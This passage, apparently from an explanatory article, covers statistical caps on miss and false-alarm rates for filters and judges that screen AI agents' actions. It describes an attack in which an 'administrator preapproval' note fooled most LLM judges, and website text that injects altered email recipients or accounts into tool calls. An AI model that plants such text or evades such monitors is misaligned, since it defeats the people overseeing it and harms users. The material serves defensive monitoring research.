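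Some methods account for changes that the agent causes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts with data from a policy whose risk is already acceptable and limits how far a new policy may depart from that policy. Because the developer can calculate how likely each policy is to take each action, they can reweight the old data to represent the new policy. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) extends risk control to agents that keep learning from data they have influenced.

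The threshold can also be adjusted as outcomes come in. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) can guarantee a cap on long-run risk this way, without assumptions about the data. But the first month can still be terrible even if the long-run average is good, and adjusting the threshold after a miss is little use if the miss destroyed the system. In Kotte's tests, one such method worked well when the data changed gradually. When the data set changed abruptly, it exceeded its cap in 14 of 16 cases, as often as a fixed threshold did.

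Attackers look for inputs that the calibration data lack. When Ray added a short note about "administrator preapproval" to the text the judges read, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by η at each of H steps, a cap of δ on the rate of unsafe runs loosens to δ + Hη. With a 5% cap and a rise of 20 points, the bound is 25% for one step and exceeds 100% for five, so it no longer guarantees anything. A developer can restore the original cap by calibrating to a stricter one, but only if η is known and smaller than δ/H.

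An average can also hide a group that gets almost no protection. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual fields of an agent's tool calls. Text from a website may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it shouldn't decide the recipient. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as recipients and accounts, made up 12% of all fields in the paper's data. If every violation occurs in these fields, a 1% cap on violations across all fields allows about 8% of them to be violated (1% / 0.12). In one test with an overall cap of 10%, only 2.9% of all fields were violated, but the filter let through every attacked recipient or account field.

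Rahman and colleagues therefore give each kind of field its own cap and threshold. With a 1% cap, this kept violations in recipient and account fields at or below 0.3%, but it greatly reduced task completion. Agents completed 35.1% of tasks without a defence, 27.4% with one overall cap and 9.9% with separate caps. When the software restored the user's original value instead of rejecting the call, completion with separate caps rose to 25.2%. Passwords and other credentials were too rare for a separate guarantee, with at most 22 examples for any model, so a single guarantee had to cover them and other high-risk fields together.

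### How many dangerous examples a cap needs

A filter with miss rate m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of making no misses in n independent trials. Setting this equal to 5% gives m ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 dangerous examples without a miss, a developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. The exact minimum is 299 examples, rising to 473 if the filter misses one and 628 if it misses two.

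Few developers have that many dangerous actions to test on. Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode contained 52 real ones, so even catching all of them would have shown only that the miss rate was below 5.6%. Harmless actions are much easier to collect, which is probably one reason so many researchers cap false alarms instead of misses.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, converts a risk tolerance into a minimum number of red-team trials, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. The calculation compares two hypotheses: the model causes harm at rate p, or at only half that rate. If n trials produce no harm, the odds of the higher rate shrink by the factor

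[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is at first equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Release is then justified once the odds that the model is unsafe have fallen by a factor of 100, to 1 to 100.

| Harm rate p | Trials to rule out rate p with 95% confidence | Trials to shrink the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
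| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

This calculation needs a loss ratio and a prior probability, so deciding how much evidence is enough still depends on the costs. At a harm rate of 1%, 478 trials would be enough if the prior odds of the higher rate were only 1 to 9.

The trials also have to be independent. Many benchmarks contain variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the others. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is their correlation. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts count as only about 88 independent ones.

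Better testers can reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a team of experts succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Each failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, so three independent failures are enough to cut them by a factor of 100. An attempt here is a whole campaign, however many prompts it contains. But the developer has to test the team on models known to be unsafe to learn that its success rate is 90%, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a rate.

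### Where the caps come from

Setting a cap is a value judgement. Mathematics can be used to show that a filter meets a 1% cap, but not why 1% is acceptable and 2% is not. Some caps are only conventions, like the cost limit of 25 in safe reinforcement learning. Tehabsim and colleagues, for instance, use 5% to allow comparison with earlier studies and 1% as a stricter setting for deployment.

Reviewers' capacity is a more substantial reason for choosing a threshold. *Gate AI* (2026), a report on a security product, limits false alarms to 1% because operators say that users start to ignore or bypass the detector above roughly that rate. It calls the figure "a deployment choice, not a theoretical constant". If a company's staff can review 100 false alarms a day and its agents take 20,000 harmless actions a day, its limit is 0.5%. If the agents' workload doubles, the limit has to fall to 0.25%,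 even though no action has become more dangerous. This reasoning also doesn't determine how many misses are acceptable.

A cap on misses could instead require the filter to do at least as well as the person it replaces. But Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, so matching them would permit a miss rate of 86%. Matching the participants in Yan's experiment would permit about 40%. An agent may also work much faster than a person. If it takes ten times as many actions, the same miss rate leads to ten times as many accidents. Human performance is therefore a reasonable minimum for a filter, but matching it is a poor reason to stop improving the filter.

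Engineering standards set limits according to the possible damage. The international standard IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems has four levels for functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. The function may fail in up to one demand in 10 at the lowest level and up to one in 10,000 at the highest. If each dangerous action counted as a demand on the filter, these limits would become caps on the miss rate. By the rule of three, showing that a filter meets the strictest cap would take about 30,000 dangerous examples without a miss. Engineers choose the level based on the severity and likelihood of an accident, so this approach still weighs costs, but in broad classes instead of exact amounts. That makes it the best of these justifications for a cap on misses, while reviewers' capacity is the best for a cap on false blocks.

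A designer can also set a maximum rate for each type of error before testing, but there may be no available threshold that meets both limits. For example, if a company allowed at most 1% false blocks and 10% misses, neither published setting of auto mode's classifier would qualify, because the full pipeline misses too many dangerous actions and the first stage alone blocks too many safe ones. The company would then have to improve the filter, relax a limit or keep the agent away from dangerous actions.
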